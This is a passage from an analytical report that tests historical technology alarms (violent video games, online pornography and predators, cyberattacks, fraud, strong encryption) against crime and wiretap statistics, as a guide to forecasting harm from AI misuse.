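Even an effect of 0.08 could matter for crime. Suppose that aggression follows a bell curve and that only people more than three standard deviations above the average commit serious violence, which is about 1.35 people in every 1,000. If games moved everyone up by 0.08 standard deviations, the figure would rise by 30%, to about 1.75 in 1,000. Real violence doesn't follow such a neat rule, and a change that makes children argue more may have no effect on the few who might kill. But sceptics can't dismiss the danger just by squaring a correlation; they also need to look at the crime figures.

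School shootings are poor evidence that violent games make people violent. Reporters often discover that a young killer played such games, but 68% of the boys in Przybylski and Weinstein's survey had played at least one in the past month. Even if games had no effect, roughly seven in ten teenage killers would be players. The US Secret Service and Department of Education studied 41 school attackers from 1974 to 2000 and found that only about one in eight had shown an interest in violent video games, although some of those attacks took place before such games were common.

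Youth violence as a whole fell steeply. According to US Justice Department figures, arrests of under-18s for violent crime peaked in 1994, the year after the Senate hearings began, and were 78% lower by 2020. The pandemic reduced the 2020 figure, but most of the fall came earlier, while games were becoming more popular and much more realistic.

Sceptics often favour this trend as evidence, but it can't show by itself that games are harmless. Policing, drug markets and the economy also changed over those years. If other changes would have cut a city's youth assaults from 1,000 a year to 400, and games then added 10%, there would be 440. Assaults would still have fallen by 56%, even though games had caused 40 of the remaining assaults. The trend does rule out games causing so much violence that it outweighed everything else.

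Researchers can learn more from shorter periods because policing and the economy change less. Patrick Markey and colleagues compared American crime with monthly game sales, online searches for game guides and the release dates of popular violent games. Their 2015 analysis found no surges in violence, and homicides and aggravated assaults sometimes fell when people were playing more, as Petrova (2026) recounts in *Violent video games do not drive real-world crime, national data shows*. Seasonal patterns could still distort these comparisons, since games sell best before Christmas and crime also varies by season.

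The economists Scott Cunningham, Benjamin Engelstätter and Michael Ward addressed this problem in a 2016 article by using the quality of games to help explain their sales. Well-reviewed games sell more copies, but good reviews have no obvious connection with how much crime there would otherwise have been that week. If violent games cause violence, crime should rise after an unusually good one comes out. They found no such increase, and some sign of a small decrease.

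One likely reason for a decrease is that young men who stay home on a Saturday night to play a new game aren't out getting into bar fights. This could hide a small increase in aggression, so the short-run studies can't rule out a psychological effect. They also can't detect one that takes ten years to appear. But the politicians were worried about crime, so the net effect matters more to them than the psychology.

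### The psychologists' official position

In 2015 the American Psychological Association (APA) linked violent games to aggression but not to violent crime. It revised its position in 2020, saying that the games had a small, reliable association with aggressive outcomes such as yelling and pushing, but that there was too little evidence to connect them with violent behaviour. It also said that blaming violence on games was "not scientifically sound".

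Neither side was satisfied. *Reexamining the Findings of the American Psychological Association's 2015 Task Force*, a meta-analysis published in 2020, found that violent games had only negligible links even to aggressive behaviour, so sceptics thought the APA had conceded too much. Researchers on the other side still argue that null results come from poor measures and inappropriate statistics, as they did in the 2025 re-analysis of the British survey.

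Averages may also hide harm to some children. Children and Screens' *Video Gaming and Youth Research at a Glance* (2026) calls the research mixed and says some of it points to higher risk among boys who were already aggressive or who live in high-conflict families. This is plausible, but a researcher who checks enough subgroups will usually find one that seems to be at risk.

The argument returned to the news with *Grand Theft Auto VI*, which came out in November 2026 after a 13-year wait. Dolan (2026), in *What two decades of psychology research say about Grand Theft Auto*, notes that the series was drawing renewed scrutiny along with huge audiences. A few months earlier, Kovac, in *GTA has always raised anxieties over video games and violence*, called the evidence on aggression "murkier than you might think". That fits the research on aggression, but the evidence on crime is much clearer.

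### How the alarm scores

Grossman's prediction did not come true. Huge numbers of children played shooting games, and no wave of young killers followed. California's milder claim about aggression is harder to judge. A sceptic would say that it did not come true either, while someone who trusts Prescott's figure could say that the games did cause harm, but much less than the legislators feared.

Precautions are unlikely to explain why the predicted harm never appeared. The main precaution was the age ratings that followed the Senate hearings, which probably kept some young children from playing some games. But the ratings did not keep teenagers away from violent games. Nearly half the girls and two-thirds of the boys in the British survey had played one in the past month, so the harm had plenty of opportunity to appear.

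This makes violent video games the strongest example of a false alarm in the recent history of technology, because huge numbers of people played them, researchers had decades to look for harm, and official agencies counted the crimes. Forecasters can also learn from how the experts went wrong. Someone who read Anderson's meta-analysis in 2010 had good reason to expect more noise blasts and angrier answers to questionnaires, but would have been mistaken to forecast more murders. Similarly, a test of whether an AI system can write a convincing phishing email is only a proxy for how many people lose money.

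The video game case should count heavily against predictions that a new technology will make its ordinary users violent. It is much less useful for forecasting harm from AI misuse, because a fraudster who asks a chatbot for help already intends to do harm.

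## Did the early internet bring the crimes that were predicted?

Many fears about the early internet were that it would help people who already meant harm. This makes them a closer match for AI misuse than the fear of violent video games. Journalists and politicians warned that children would be exposed to large amounts of pornography, that predators would look for victims in chat rooms and that hackers would shut down power grids. Some of these harms stayed rare, but other harms grew enormously, including fraud and the trade in images of child sexual abuse, neither of which was a main focus of the warnings.

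Two American organisations have counted crime reports for most of the time the public has used the internet. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit funded mostly by the federal government, runs the CyberTipline, which takes reports of suspected child sexual exploitation. The FBI runs the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), where victims report online crime. The figures below come from NCMEC's *CY 2023 Report to the Committees on Appropriations* (2024), NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* and the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026).

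| Year | Reports to the CyberTipline | Losses reported to IC3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 24,442 | $17.8 million |
| 2005 | 70,768 | $183 million |
| 2010 | 223,374 | about $1 billion |
| 2015 | 4.4 million | about $1 billion |
| 2020 | 21.8 million | $4.2 billion |
| 2023 | 36.2 million | $12.5 billion |
| 2025 | 21.3 million | $20.9 billion |

This table alone doesn't show that the worst predictions came true. Neither column is a count of victims, and most of the famous predictions were about things the table doesn't cover.

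### The cyberporn cover

*Time* put "Cyberporn" on its cover on 3 July 1995, with a picture of a horrified child at a keyboard. The story relied on a study that Marty Rimm did as an electrical engineering undergraduate at Carnegie Mellon University and published in the *Georgetown Law Journal*. The study's most quoted figure was that 83.5% of the images on Usenet, a collection of online discussion groups, were pornographic. Senator James Exon recited the statistics on the Senate floor, according to *The Barnum of Cyberporn* in The Ethical Spectacle. Senator Charles Grassley used them to justify his own bill, according to *Cyberporn study* in 21stC, Columbia University's research magazine.

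Critics found serious flaws in the study within weeks. Most of Rimm's material came from commercial bulletin boards that sold pornography to adults. According to the R Street Institute's *The ‘cyberporn’ scare of 1995, and the early Web’s corrective power*, Mike Godwin, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, compared this to surveying the adult bookshops of Times Square and applying the results to Barnes & Noble. He also noticed that *Time* had used the study to show a trend after calling it the first of its kind, which meant there was no earlier study to compare it with.

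Donna Hoffman and Thomas Novak of Vanderbilt University made the most damaging objection, using Rimm's own numbers. About 3% of Usenet messages were in groups that carried pornographic pictures, and Usenet made up about 11% of internet traffic:

0.03 × 0.11 = 0.0033, or about a third of 1%

According to EFF's *TIME Magazine's Moral Mazes*, Hoffman had expressed doubts about the study before the story ran, but *Time* did not tell its readers. Twenty years later the story's author, Philip Elmer-DeWitt, called it the worst he had written in 35 years at the company, though he still defended its prose in *Finding Marty Rimm* (2015).

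The alarm began before Rimm's study was publicized. The Senate had voted 84 to 16 for Exon's proposal about two weeks before the magazine went on sale. The proposal became the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which made it a crime to send "indecent" material to minors or to display "patently offensive" material where they could see it. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down those provisions because they would also have suppressed much speech that adults have a right to send and receive.

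Web users had shown that pornography was a tiny part of the internet in 1995, and Poynter (2015), the journalism institute, described their correction of a national magazine as a triumph for the young web. But Exon was also worried that children would come across pornography online, and they did. Researchers at the University of New Hampshire asked American internet users aged 10 to 17 whether, in the past year, they had seen sexual material they did not want to see. The share who said yes was 25% in 2000, 34% in 2005 and 23% in 2010. In a 2022 survey by the advocacy group Common Sense Media, 73% of American teenagers said they had watched pornography online, on purpose or by accident.

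The prediction largely came true, although the statistic used to support it was worthless. Exon also warned that the pornography would harm children, but he was too vague about the harm for anyone to judge now whether he was right.

### Predators in chat rooms and on MySpace

By the late 1990s, news stories about the internet described men who posed as teenagers, lured children to meetings and then raped or abducted them. After MySpace became popular, the men in these stories picked their victims by reading profiles there. In 2007 a federal prosecutor said that girls who posted personal details on the site were "setting themselves up for disaster".

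Wolak, Finkelhor and colleagues (2008) quoted that warning in *Online “Predators” and Their Victims* and compared it with police investigators' accounts. They had surveyed 2,576 law enforcement agencies about arrests between July 2000 and June 2001, then interviewed investigators about a sample of 612 cases. In 129 of these, the offender had met the victim online.

The offenders seldom matched the news stories. Only 5% had pretended to be teenagers. Almost all the victims were between 13 and 17, and none was younger than 12. Most knew they were talking to an adult, and most who went to meet the offender expected sex. Of the victims who had sex with the offender in person, 73% did so more than once. Offenders used threats or violence in 5% of cases, and none of them abducted anyone. Most of the men still committed a serious crime, because the children were too young to consent, but the crime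 was closer to statutory rape than to kidnapping.

Wolak and her colleagues estimated that police made about 500 such arrests nationwide in a year, roughly 7% of the number of arrests for statutory rape in 2000. In 2007 they interviewed police more than 400 times for a follow-up study and found no case of an offender using a social networking profile to stalk and abduct a child.

Arrest counts miss some of these crimes, because a 14-year-old who believes she is in love is unlikely to call the police. The parents of an abducted child do call, so the missing cases probably make the stereotypical abduction look like a larger share of these crimes than it is. The researchers also had no obvious motive to play down the danger, since much of their funding came from the Justice Department and from NCMEC itself.

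State attorneys general had meanwhile pressed MySpace and other companies to set up an inquiry, directed by Harvard's Berkman Center. According to the Berkman Center's *Internet Safety Technical Task Force Releases Final Report*, the task force's 29 members included internet businesses, nonprofits and academics. Its report, *Enhancing Child Safety & Online Technologies* (2008), disappointed some of the officials who had asked for it. TIME's summary of the findings, also titled *Enhancing Child Safety & Online Technologies*, said the internet "may not be as dangerous as we think" and that bullying by other children might be the more common problem. Richard Blumenthal, then attorney general of Connecticut, objected that adults were soliciting children online every day. Both claims could be right, because a risk that is small for each child can still produce a new case every day in a country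 with tens of millions of children.

The wider figures show that the internet did not bring an epidemic of child abuse. Finkelhor and his colleague Lisa Jones found that American child protection agencies confirmed about 62% fewer cases of sexual abuse in 2010 than in 1992. Those agencies mostly deal with abuse by parents and other carers, so their figures would miss much of the abuse by men in chat rooms. But teenagers also reported far fewer sexual assaults in the federal crime survey, which covers every kind of offender. In the New Hampshire surveys, the share of young internet users who had received an unwanted sexual approach online fell from 19% in 2000 to 9% in 2010. Abuse might still have fallen faster without the internet.

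Strangers later endangered teenagers in another way, through financial *sextortion*. Criminals use fake accounts to persuade teenagers, usually boys, to send a nude picture, and then threaten to publish it unless they pay. NCMEC (2026) received more than 50,000 reports of this in 2025, up from about 36,000 in 2024. It knows of at least three dozen American boys who killed themselves after becoming victims. Most of the warnings in 2007 were about girls and face-to-face meetings, but these criminals usually target boys and never have to meet them, and may be on another continent.

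### What the CyberTipline counts

The CyberTipline opened in March 1998 and received 4,560 reports that year, according to NCMEC's yearly table, although the text of the same document gives 2,772. In 2023 it received 36.2 million. The number of reports doesn't measure the number of victims, though newspapers have often presented this growth as an explosion of child abuse.

More than 99% of reports come from technology companies. American law doesn't require them to look for abuse images, but they must report any they find. Most of the large ones do look, using software that compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known images. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, filed more than 84% of all reports in every year from 2019 to 2023, according to *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (Grimm, 2024). The total therefore depends heavily on how hard Meta searches.

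Many reports are also about the same pictures. In 2025, 48% of the images and only 28% of the videos that companies sent were unique. One child's pictures have appeared in submissions to NCMEC more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. Each new copy can hurt the person in it, but it doesn't add to the number of victims.

Some people who share these images do not intend to harm a child. Meta examined 150 accounts it had reported and judged that more than three-quarters showed no such intent. Some users were expressing outrage, others thought the picture was funny, and others were teenagers exchanging pictures of themselves. The sample is small and Meta has an interest in the result. But NCMEC, which has no such interest, classed roughly half of its 2023 reports as "informational", meaning they contained too little to act on or concerned a familiar image that people were sharing as a joke or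 in disgust. A thousand people angrily reposting one shocking video can produce a thousand reports about the same child.

Counts of identified children, by contrast, are too low. NCMEC added 1,986 newly identified victims to its database in 2023 and opened files on 8,160 new sets of images whose victims police had not yet identified. American police usually don't have to send it the material they seize, so it never hears of many children. The number of children behind one year's reports is probably well above 2,000 and far below 36 million, a range too wide to be very useful.

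NCMEC's records are more useful on who the abusers were. Police had supplied that information for about 1.26 million of the unique images and videos its staff reviewed in 2023. The offenders included the victim's father in 29% of these files and a stranger in 0.4%. About 6% fell into a category that covers online enticement and pictures the child had taken. These percentages count files, not children, so a few fathers who produced many files could distort them. Relatives are also easier to identify than strangers. But these distortions probably don't explain all of such a wide gap. The internet gave men who were abusing children at home a way to trade the pictures.

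Researchers disagree about how fast the trade has grown. Bursztein, Bright and colleagues at Google, NCMEC and the child-safety group Thorn called the growth exponential in *Rethinking the Detection of Child Sexual Abuse Imagery on the Internet*. Grimm found that a straight line fits the period since 2014 much better, with about 3.9 million more reports each year, and he attributes most of the rise to growth in social media accounts. His own figures suggest that an increase in reports per account was at least as important. Reports rose about 33-fold between 2014 and 2023, while reports per thousand accounts rose from roughly one to almost eight, which means the number of accounts only about quadrupled. Better detection or more abuse images could explain the increase per account, but nobody has published the data needed to separate the two.

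The recent fall is just as hard to interpret. Reports to the CyberTipline dropped from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024. NCMEC (2025) explained that companies could now bundle reports about a single viral image, that some companies had submitted fewer reports, and that more messages were encrypted. Thorn's *What the 2024 NCMEC CyberTipline Report says about child safety* gives a figure of 29.2 million separate incidents after unbundling, which reduces the fall from 43% to about 19%. Reports of child sex trafficking rose by 323% in 2025, largely because a new law required companies to report it. Amazon submitted 1.1 million of that year's reports after finding suspected abuse images in data for training AI, but it provided no information that could identify an offender or a victim.

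Even after all these discounts, the trade in child sexual abuse images is huge. Companies sent NCMEC 13.9 million different images in 2025. British newspapers were worried about the trade by 1996, but the American uproar of 1995 was mainly about ordinary pornography. Anyone who judges that uproar only by Rimm's 83.5% figure will count it as a false alarm and miss one of the internet's worst harms.

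### The attack that experts expected

Elon University keeps a database of predictions about the internet from 1990 to 1995. Most of the people in it who discussed attacks on networks expected them to happen. The doubters tended to oppose government regulation, which gave them a political reason to play down the danger.

Eric Schmidt, then chief technology officer at Sun Microsystems, told the *New York Times* in 1995 that viruses would be an "extraordinarily serious problem" within a few years. He said a criminal with a gun might attack one person, but with a network he could attack a million, and added, "It's like an atomic bomb." His prediction about viruses came true on schedule. In May 2000, an email with the subject line "ILOVEYOU" infected millions of computers within days. Their owners lost files and working time, which was serious but far less harm than the comparison to an atomic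 bomb suggested.

In 1994, the security specialists Steven Bellovin and William Cheswick made the more restrained prediction that the problem of network security would change over the years but not go away. They were right, but the prediction was so safe that it deserves little credit.

In 2004 Elon University and the Pew Internet project asked experts whether they agreed that a "devastating attack" would hit America's information networks or power grid within ten years. About two-thirds of the nearly 1,300 experts agreed and only 11% disagreed. By 2014 there had been serious data thefts and some damaging attacks abroad, but nothing in the United States that most people would call devastating. The first known blackout caused by hackers came in December 2015, when they cut power to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine for several hours.

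In 2014 Pew and Elon asked experts for another prediction, this time about whether a major cyber-attack would, by 2025, have caused widespread harm to a nation's security and its capacity to defend itself and its people. They defined widespread harm as significant loss of life or losses of tens of billions of dollars. Of those who answered, 61% said yes. The closest case is probably NotPetya, malicious software that Russian military hackers released in Ukraine in June 2017. It spread around the world and wiped computers at firms such as the shipping company Maersk. The White House put the damage at about $10 billion, and no deaths are known. On a strict reading the prediction failed, though a generous reading would count NotPetya as another form of the predicted harm.

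Thierer's doubts about a "digital Pearl Harbor" have proved right so far, but neglecting computer security because of them would have been a costly mistake. While experts waited for one enormous attack, criminals carried out a very large number of smaller ones, including thousands of ransomware attacks, in which they lock up a victim's files and demand payment.

### Fraud

The Elon database also includes a 1993 warning from the writer Howard Rheingold, who told *Newsweek* readers that online communities could lead to "cybercads and charlatans who use the medium to swindle others". He gave no date or amount. Fraud never caused the kind of uproar that pornography did, but it became the largest of the internet crimes measured in money.

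Complaints to IC3 grew about 20-fold, from 49,711 in 2001 to just over a million in 2025, and reported losses grew about 1,170-fold. Prices rose by about 80% over that period, and the number of American adults online roughly doubled. After adjusting for both, reported losses per internet user grew about 300-fold.

Some of that rise came from more victims learning that they could report to IC3, which had opened only in 2000 and which few of them had heard of at first. But greater awareness can't explain why the average loss per complaint rose from about $360 to about $20,700. It is also a poor explanation for the growth between 2020 and 2025, when the centre was already well known, yet complaints rose by 27% and losses quintupled.

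The IC3 total consists of what people choose to report, after FBI analysts have adjusted some of the figures and removed duplicates where they can. Someone who complains twice may still be counted twice. For ransomware, the total omits lost business and the cost of repairs, which can be much larger than the ransom. Many victims never complain, out of shame or because they see no point.

The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, tried to account for unreported losses. It put the true total for 2025 at $148.2 billion, about seven times the reported $20.9 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The group's estimate for cryptocurrency losses, $80.7 billion, is also about seven times the reported amount, so it seems to have used one multiplier throughout. That would exaggerate the total if people are more likely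 to report large losses than small ones, which seems probable. Actual losses were probably well above the reported figure, but $148 billion is a rough guess.

The victims differ from the people the early alarm was about. Among those who gave their age, people over 60 reported losing $7.7 billion in 2025, while people under 20 reported losing $67 million. Fake cryptocurrency investments caused the largest losses, at $7.2 billion. The FBI attributes most of these scams to organised gangs in Southeast Asia, which force trafficked people to carry them out.

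Fraud probably grew so much more than abduction because the internet gave fraudsters more *uplift* than it gave abductors. Uplift is how much a tool increases a wrongdoer's chance of success, or the harm done, compared with what was already available. A fraudster in Cambodia can write to a million Americans for almost nothing and take payment within minutes, while a man who wants to abduct a child still has to travel to her town and risk arrest. Someone forecasting in 1995 could have worked this out by asking which crimes were limited by the cost of reaching victims, a question that is also worth asking about AI.

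### What laws and policing may have prevented

Some of the feared harms may have stayed rare because of a *prevention effect*, meaning that people acted on the warnings in time.

The Communications Decency Act's ban on indecency can't have prevented much, because judges blocked it within months. But Section 230, another part of the act, survived. It shields websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Critics say that it lets companies ignore harm, but it has also made it legally safer for them to police their own sites, because it protects them when they remove material they consider offensive.

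Police may have prevented some crimes by posing as children in chat rooms. The New Hampshire researchers estimated that arrests for soliciting undercover officers rose from 644 in 2000 to 3,100 in 2006, while arrests for crimes against real children whom offenders had met online rose only from about 500 to 615. Some of the men caught in these stings would otherwise have found a real 13-year-old. MySpace said in 2009 that it had removed 90,000 registered sex offenders in two years, though nobody knows how many were looking for children. But online policing cannot have started the general decline in child abuse, which began in the early 1990s, before most children had used the internet.

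When a change in EU law stopped companies from voluntarily scanning for abuse images in December 2020, CyberTipline reports about EU countries fell by about 58%, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*. A temporary exemption later let companies resume scanning, but it expired on 3 April 2026. It is very unlikely that the number of abuse images in Europe fell by 58% in 2020. More of them probably stayed online because companies weren't scanning for them, so the CyberTipline figures can look worse when an effort to remove abuse images succeeds and better when it is abandoned.

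Warnings about viruses also led to security fixes. After a series of damaging worms, programs that spread from computer to computer without help, Microsoft released a major Windows update in August 2004 that turned on a firewall by default. Worms of that kind became less common afterwards. If the experts who answered Elon University's survey that year overestimated the danger, it may be partly because engineers shared their fears and acted on them.

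Fraud shows much less sign of prevention. The FBI runs an operation called Level Up to warn people it believes cryptocurrency scammers are deceiving, often before they have sent all their money. It estimates that these warnings have reduced potential losses by more than $500 million since 2024, about 7% of what Americans reported losing to such scams in 2025 alone.

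## Did strong encryption protect criminals as police predicted?

In the 1990s, American police predicted that encryption would let criminals plan in secret and leave investigators almost helpless. Criminals did gain that secrecy, though it took about twenty years, but police were mostly wrong that investigators would be helpless. Encryption also made ransomware and anonymous drug markets possible. Police had said little about either in their warnings, though other people had described both long before they became common.

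Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. Encryption is *strong* when nobody knows a practical way to read the message without the key, even with a supercomputer. In *end-to-end encryption*, only the sender's and the recipient's devices hold the keys. The company that carries the message can't read it, so it can't give the police the text even if a judge orders it to. The phone company still knows where each phone is, and the messaging company may know who wrote to whom and when.

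### The case for a spare key

In March 1995 Louis Freeh, then director of the FBI, told a House committee that without a solution soon, drug cartels, terrorists and kidnappers would use telephones "with impunity", according to an extract kept by MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL. In *Encryption*, Freeh (1997) told senators that unbreakable encryption "ultimately will devastate our ability to fight crime". He wanted a trusted outsider, such as a bank, to hold a copy of every key and give it to police with legal authority. He had little evidence of harm so far, since encryption had frustrated only 12 of the FBI's court-authorised interceptions in 1996, up from 5 the year before. In The Register's *Crypto must be controlled* (2000), he was still asking for access to keys, and by then he could cite 53 cases in a year in which the FBI had failed to decrypt files.

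The White House had already tried something similar in April 1993, when it announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls while leaving the government a way in. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) explains how it worked. At the start of a call, each chip sent a block of data containing the key for that call, encrypted with a second key specific to that chip. Two agencies each held half of the second key, and police with a wiretap order could collect both halves and unlock the call. To stop criminals from leaving out the block, the receiving chip would not work until it got one that looked valid.

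Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Labs, found that this check was only 16 bits long, so a device could try random blocks until one passed, which would take about 65,536 (2^16) attempts. A criminal could then use the government's own encryption without the government being able to listen. Only AT&T ever made a full product with the chip. According to EFF, the proposal was dead by 1996.

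The chip's opponents had warned that the government might not be able to keep intruders out of a database that held the keys to everyone's phone calls. Fifteen computer scientists and security specialists, including Blaze, revived the objection twenty years later in *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015). They argued that a law guaranteeing police access would force companies to make their systems less secure.

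In 2014 Apple began to encrypt iPhones by default in a way that Apple itself could not undo. James Comey, the FBI's new director, warned in his speech *Going Dark* that encryption threatened to lead everyone "to a very dark place" (Comey, 2014). He called it a misconception that built-in access would be a back door for hackers. He wanted a "front door", and thought engineers could handle the risks if they planned for access from the start. He described murders and other crimes that police had solved with evidence from phones, but acknowledged that these were all cases where police had managed to get the evidence. The cases show why phones matter to detectives, but they don't help in estimating how often encryption stops them.

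### How often encryption defeats a wiretap

Since 2000, US law has required the courts to publish how often police wiretaps encounter encryption and how often it keeps investigators from reading the messages. U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025* has the latest figures. Engadget's *US wiretap operations encountering encryption fell in 2015* (2016) gives the 2015 counts, and the law firm Zuckerman Spaeder gives those for 2020.

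| Year | Wiretaps authorised | Met encryption | Police could not decrypt | Share of all wiretaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 1,773 | 13 | 0 | 0% |
| 2015 | 4,148 | 13 | 11 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 2,377 | 398 | 383 | 16% |
| 2024 | about 2,280 | 608 | 533 | 23% |
| 2025 | 1,735 | 525 | 486 | 28% |

For more than a decade, these reports made Freeh's prediction look wrong. In July 2013, Boing Boing (2013) relayed a *Wired* report that encryption had thwarted court-approved taps for the first time. In 2015, the year after Comey's speech, state police encountered encryption in only seven taps, down from 22. The numbers rose sharply after WhatsApp introduced end-to-end encryption by default for more than a billion people in April 2016.

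The 28% for 2025 is probably a little low. Judges reported 329 taps for which prosecutors sent in no details. If those taps are missing from the encryption counts, which seems likely, encryption defeated about 35% of the rest.

The government caused some of the delay. In the 1990s American law classed encryption as a munition, and companies needed a licence from the State Department to export it. Blaze recalls that this discouraged companies from putting strong encryption into their products at all. The government relaxed the rules in 2000, so the rules can't explain why wiretaps stayed readable for another decade. The likelier reason is that encryption was a nuisance to use until someone built it into an app that people already had.

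### Taps that nobody asked for

The FBI has long complained that these reports miss most of the problem. Amy Hess, a senior FBI official, told The Intercept (2015) that agents who expect a suspect to use an encrypted device are "not going to pursue it". The statistics leave out taps that agents never request.

She was right that this can happen, and the number of taps fell by 58% between 2015 and 2025. Suppose that encryption caused the whole of that fall. Adding the 2,413 missing taps to the 486 that failed gives the largest loss the figures could support:

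(2,413 + 486) ÷ 4,148 = 0.70, or 70% of the taps of 2015

The true share is probably much lower. Police had 1,773 taps in 2005, when encryption was not holding them back, and almost the same number in 2025. The courts also give other reasons for the latest fall. The Drug Enforcement Administration had cleared a backlog in 2024, and Homeland Security investigators lost time to government shutdowns.

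The counts also leave out taps in national security cases, which a separate law covers. That may be why Freeh reported 12 frustrated interceptions in 1996, while the courts found no encrypted federal taps in 2005. A tap that encounters encryption may still be useful, since the suspect may also make unencrypted calls. Arrests from wiretaps rose 3% in 2025, to 5,633, even though there were 24% fewer taps.

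For seven months, FBI leaders said that encryption had kept them out of 7,775 phones in a single year. *The FBI Said Phone Encryption Was Stymying It in Almost 8,000 Cases* (Meyer, 2018) called this figure a big exaggeration. Officials admitted to "significant over-counting" from three separate databases, according to *FBI overstated encryption problem with cell phones* (Associated Press, 2018). *The Washington Post* put the true number between 1,000 and 2,000, so the FBI had exaggerated by a factor of about four to eight. The FBI had used the inflated number to support a $21.6 million budget request (Stanford CIS, 2018).

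The FBI blamed a programming error for the inflated count, and a thousand locked phones would still be an obstacle. But people who had a reason to want a large number repeated the mistake in speeches for months. The Justice Department's inspector general had also criticised the FBI over its most famous locked phone, which belonged to one of the San Bernardino attackers of 2015. The unit responsible for unlocking it had sought outside help only the day before the government asked a court to make Apple assist. A private company then unlocked the phone.

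### Police inside the criminals' phones

Many drug traffickers did not trust ordinary apps and paid high prices for modified phones from specialist companies such as EncroChat, which had about 60,000 users when French and Dutch police broke into its system in 2020. Officers read the messages for weeks while users, believing they were private, discussed shipments and murders. By June 2023 the European police agency Europol had counted 6,558 arrests. Police got into a rival service, Sky ECC, in 2021, and the FBI secretly ran another, ANOM, with about 12,000 phones.

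In these operations, police exploited badly run servers, tampered phones or, with ANOM, ownership of the company. They never had to break the encryption itself. Hartel and van Wegberg (2021) explain in *Going dark?* that Dutch police could lawfully attack such companies because they had good reason to suspect them of serving criminals. That argument would not work for WhatsApp, because nearly all its users are innocent. Before anyone read their messages, EncroChat's customers had several years of the impunity that Freeh predicted.

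Hartel and van Wegberg also tested whether encryption helps offenders in court. They compared three groups of defendants in 1,345 published Dutch judgments from 2015 to 2020, mostly for serious crimes. Courts convicted 93.4% of those who had used special encrypted phones, 94.8% of those who had used WhatsApp and 91.9% of those who had used neither. The differences are small enough to be due to chance.

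This is weaker evidence than it looks, because prosecutors rarely bring cases they expect to lose. If police investigate 100 traffickers and encryption ruins half of the investigations, prosecutors might take the other 50 to court and win 93% of the time. The conviction rate would be the same as without encryption, but about 46 traffickers would be convicted instead of 93. Hartel and van Wegberg say they can't tell from their data what happens in investigations that never reach court. They asked the Netherlands Forensic Institute about those and learned that no public statistics exist.

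Freeh's prediction came true only in part, and late. Encryption now keeps police from reading a large share of the messages they have permission to read, but it has not devastated their ability to fight crime. American police solved about 65% of murders in 1995 and about 61% in 2024, a modest decline with many possible causes. The same phones that hide a suspect's messages also record where he has been, and police in Freeh's day had no comparable evidence.

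### Intruders at the front door

The opposing prediction, that access built for police would attract intruders, came true much faster. In 2004 and 2005, unknown spies took over interception software in Vodafone Greece's exchanges and listened to about 100 phones, including the prime minister's.

A far bigger intrusion came to light in the United States in 2024. The Chinese hacking group Salt Typhoon got into at least nine American telecom companies, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025). At several of them, it breached the "lawful intercept" systems that hold police wiretap requests. A 1994 law had required phone companies to build in a way to intercept calls, and Comey wanted to extend that duty to newer services. The FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed in a joint statement that the hackers had copied information covered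 by court-ordered requests. A spy agency that sees these requests can learn which of its own people the FBI is watching.

Salt Typhoon supports only part of the case against built-in access. A senior FBI official said the wiretap systems were just one of several targets (Nextgov/FCW, *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say*, 2024). The hackers also stole call records and listened to some people in government and politics. If they entered the networks by other routes, they might have done most of this even if the wiretap systems hadn't existed. Still, the intrusion shows that Comey was too confident that a front door could be kept for the police alone. Nobody stole the Clipper key database, because the scheme collapsed, but the critics' warning came true in another form when hackers breached the wiretap systems.

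The FBI's response was awkward for its own campaign. In December 2024, according to Fortune (2024), officials urged telecom companies to use more encryption.

### What Meta can no longer see

The best recent evidence for the police view comes from child protection. Meta began turning on end-to-end encryption for all Facebook Messenger users in December 2023 and finished in the summer of 2024. Its software could then no longer compare pictures in those messages with known images of child abuse. Reports to the CyberTipline fell steeply in 2024.

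More than half of the fall came from the bundling of reports about viral pictures, which only Meta was doing. Souras (2025), in *Testimony of Yiota Souras*, gives the figures needed to separate that change from the drop in incidents, which went from 36.2 million to 29.2 million:

- 29.2 − 20.5 = 8.7 million fewer reports because of bundling, or 55% of the fall
- 36.2 − 29.2 = 7.0 million fewer incidents, or 45%

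Yiota Souras, NCMEC's chief lawyer, said that Facebook alone accounted for about 6.9 million fewer reports after adjusting for bundling, and named encryption as the most probable cause. If encryption caused all of Facebook's decline, it explains about 44% of the headline fall. Some of Facebook's decline may have other causes, since Google, X, Discord and Microsoft each sent at least 20% fewer reports that year and Souras could not point to a similar change at those companies. Coffren (2025), testifying for NCMEC nine months later, again blamed both encryption and companies that had reported less. In a letter to a senator, Meta (2026) stressed that grouping duplicates had "contributed significantly" to the fall, which is true but does not explain the other seven million.

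Many of the old reports contained nothing that police could use, so losing a report does not always mean losing a case. But it is hard to believe that Messenger users stopped sharing millions of abuse images in the same months that Meta lost the ability to see them. Encryption almost certainly now hides some offenders whom police would have caught in 2022, though no one knows how many.

### Extortion by encryption

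Police feared that criminals would encrypt their own secrets. In 1996 the cryptographers Adam Young of Columbia University and Moti Yung of IBM pointed out that a criminal could also encrypt someone else's data. Their method relied on *public-key cryptography*, in which one key locks a message and only a second key can unlock it.

1. The attacker puts the locking key in a virus and keeps the unlocking key at home.
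2. The virus invents a new random key on the victim's computer and scrambles the files with it.
3. It locks that random key with the attacker's key and erases the original.
4. The victim sends the locked version to the attacker, who opens it in return for payment.

An expert who takes the virus apart finds only the locking key, which cannot recover the files. An earlier attempt lacked this protection. In 1989 someone mailed out thousands of floppy disks carrying a program that scrambled the names of a victim's files and demanded $189, payable to a post office box in Panama. Specialists soon worked out how to reverse the damage, because the program contained everything they needed. Young and Yung built a working prototype of their version, which showed that it was technically possible.

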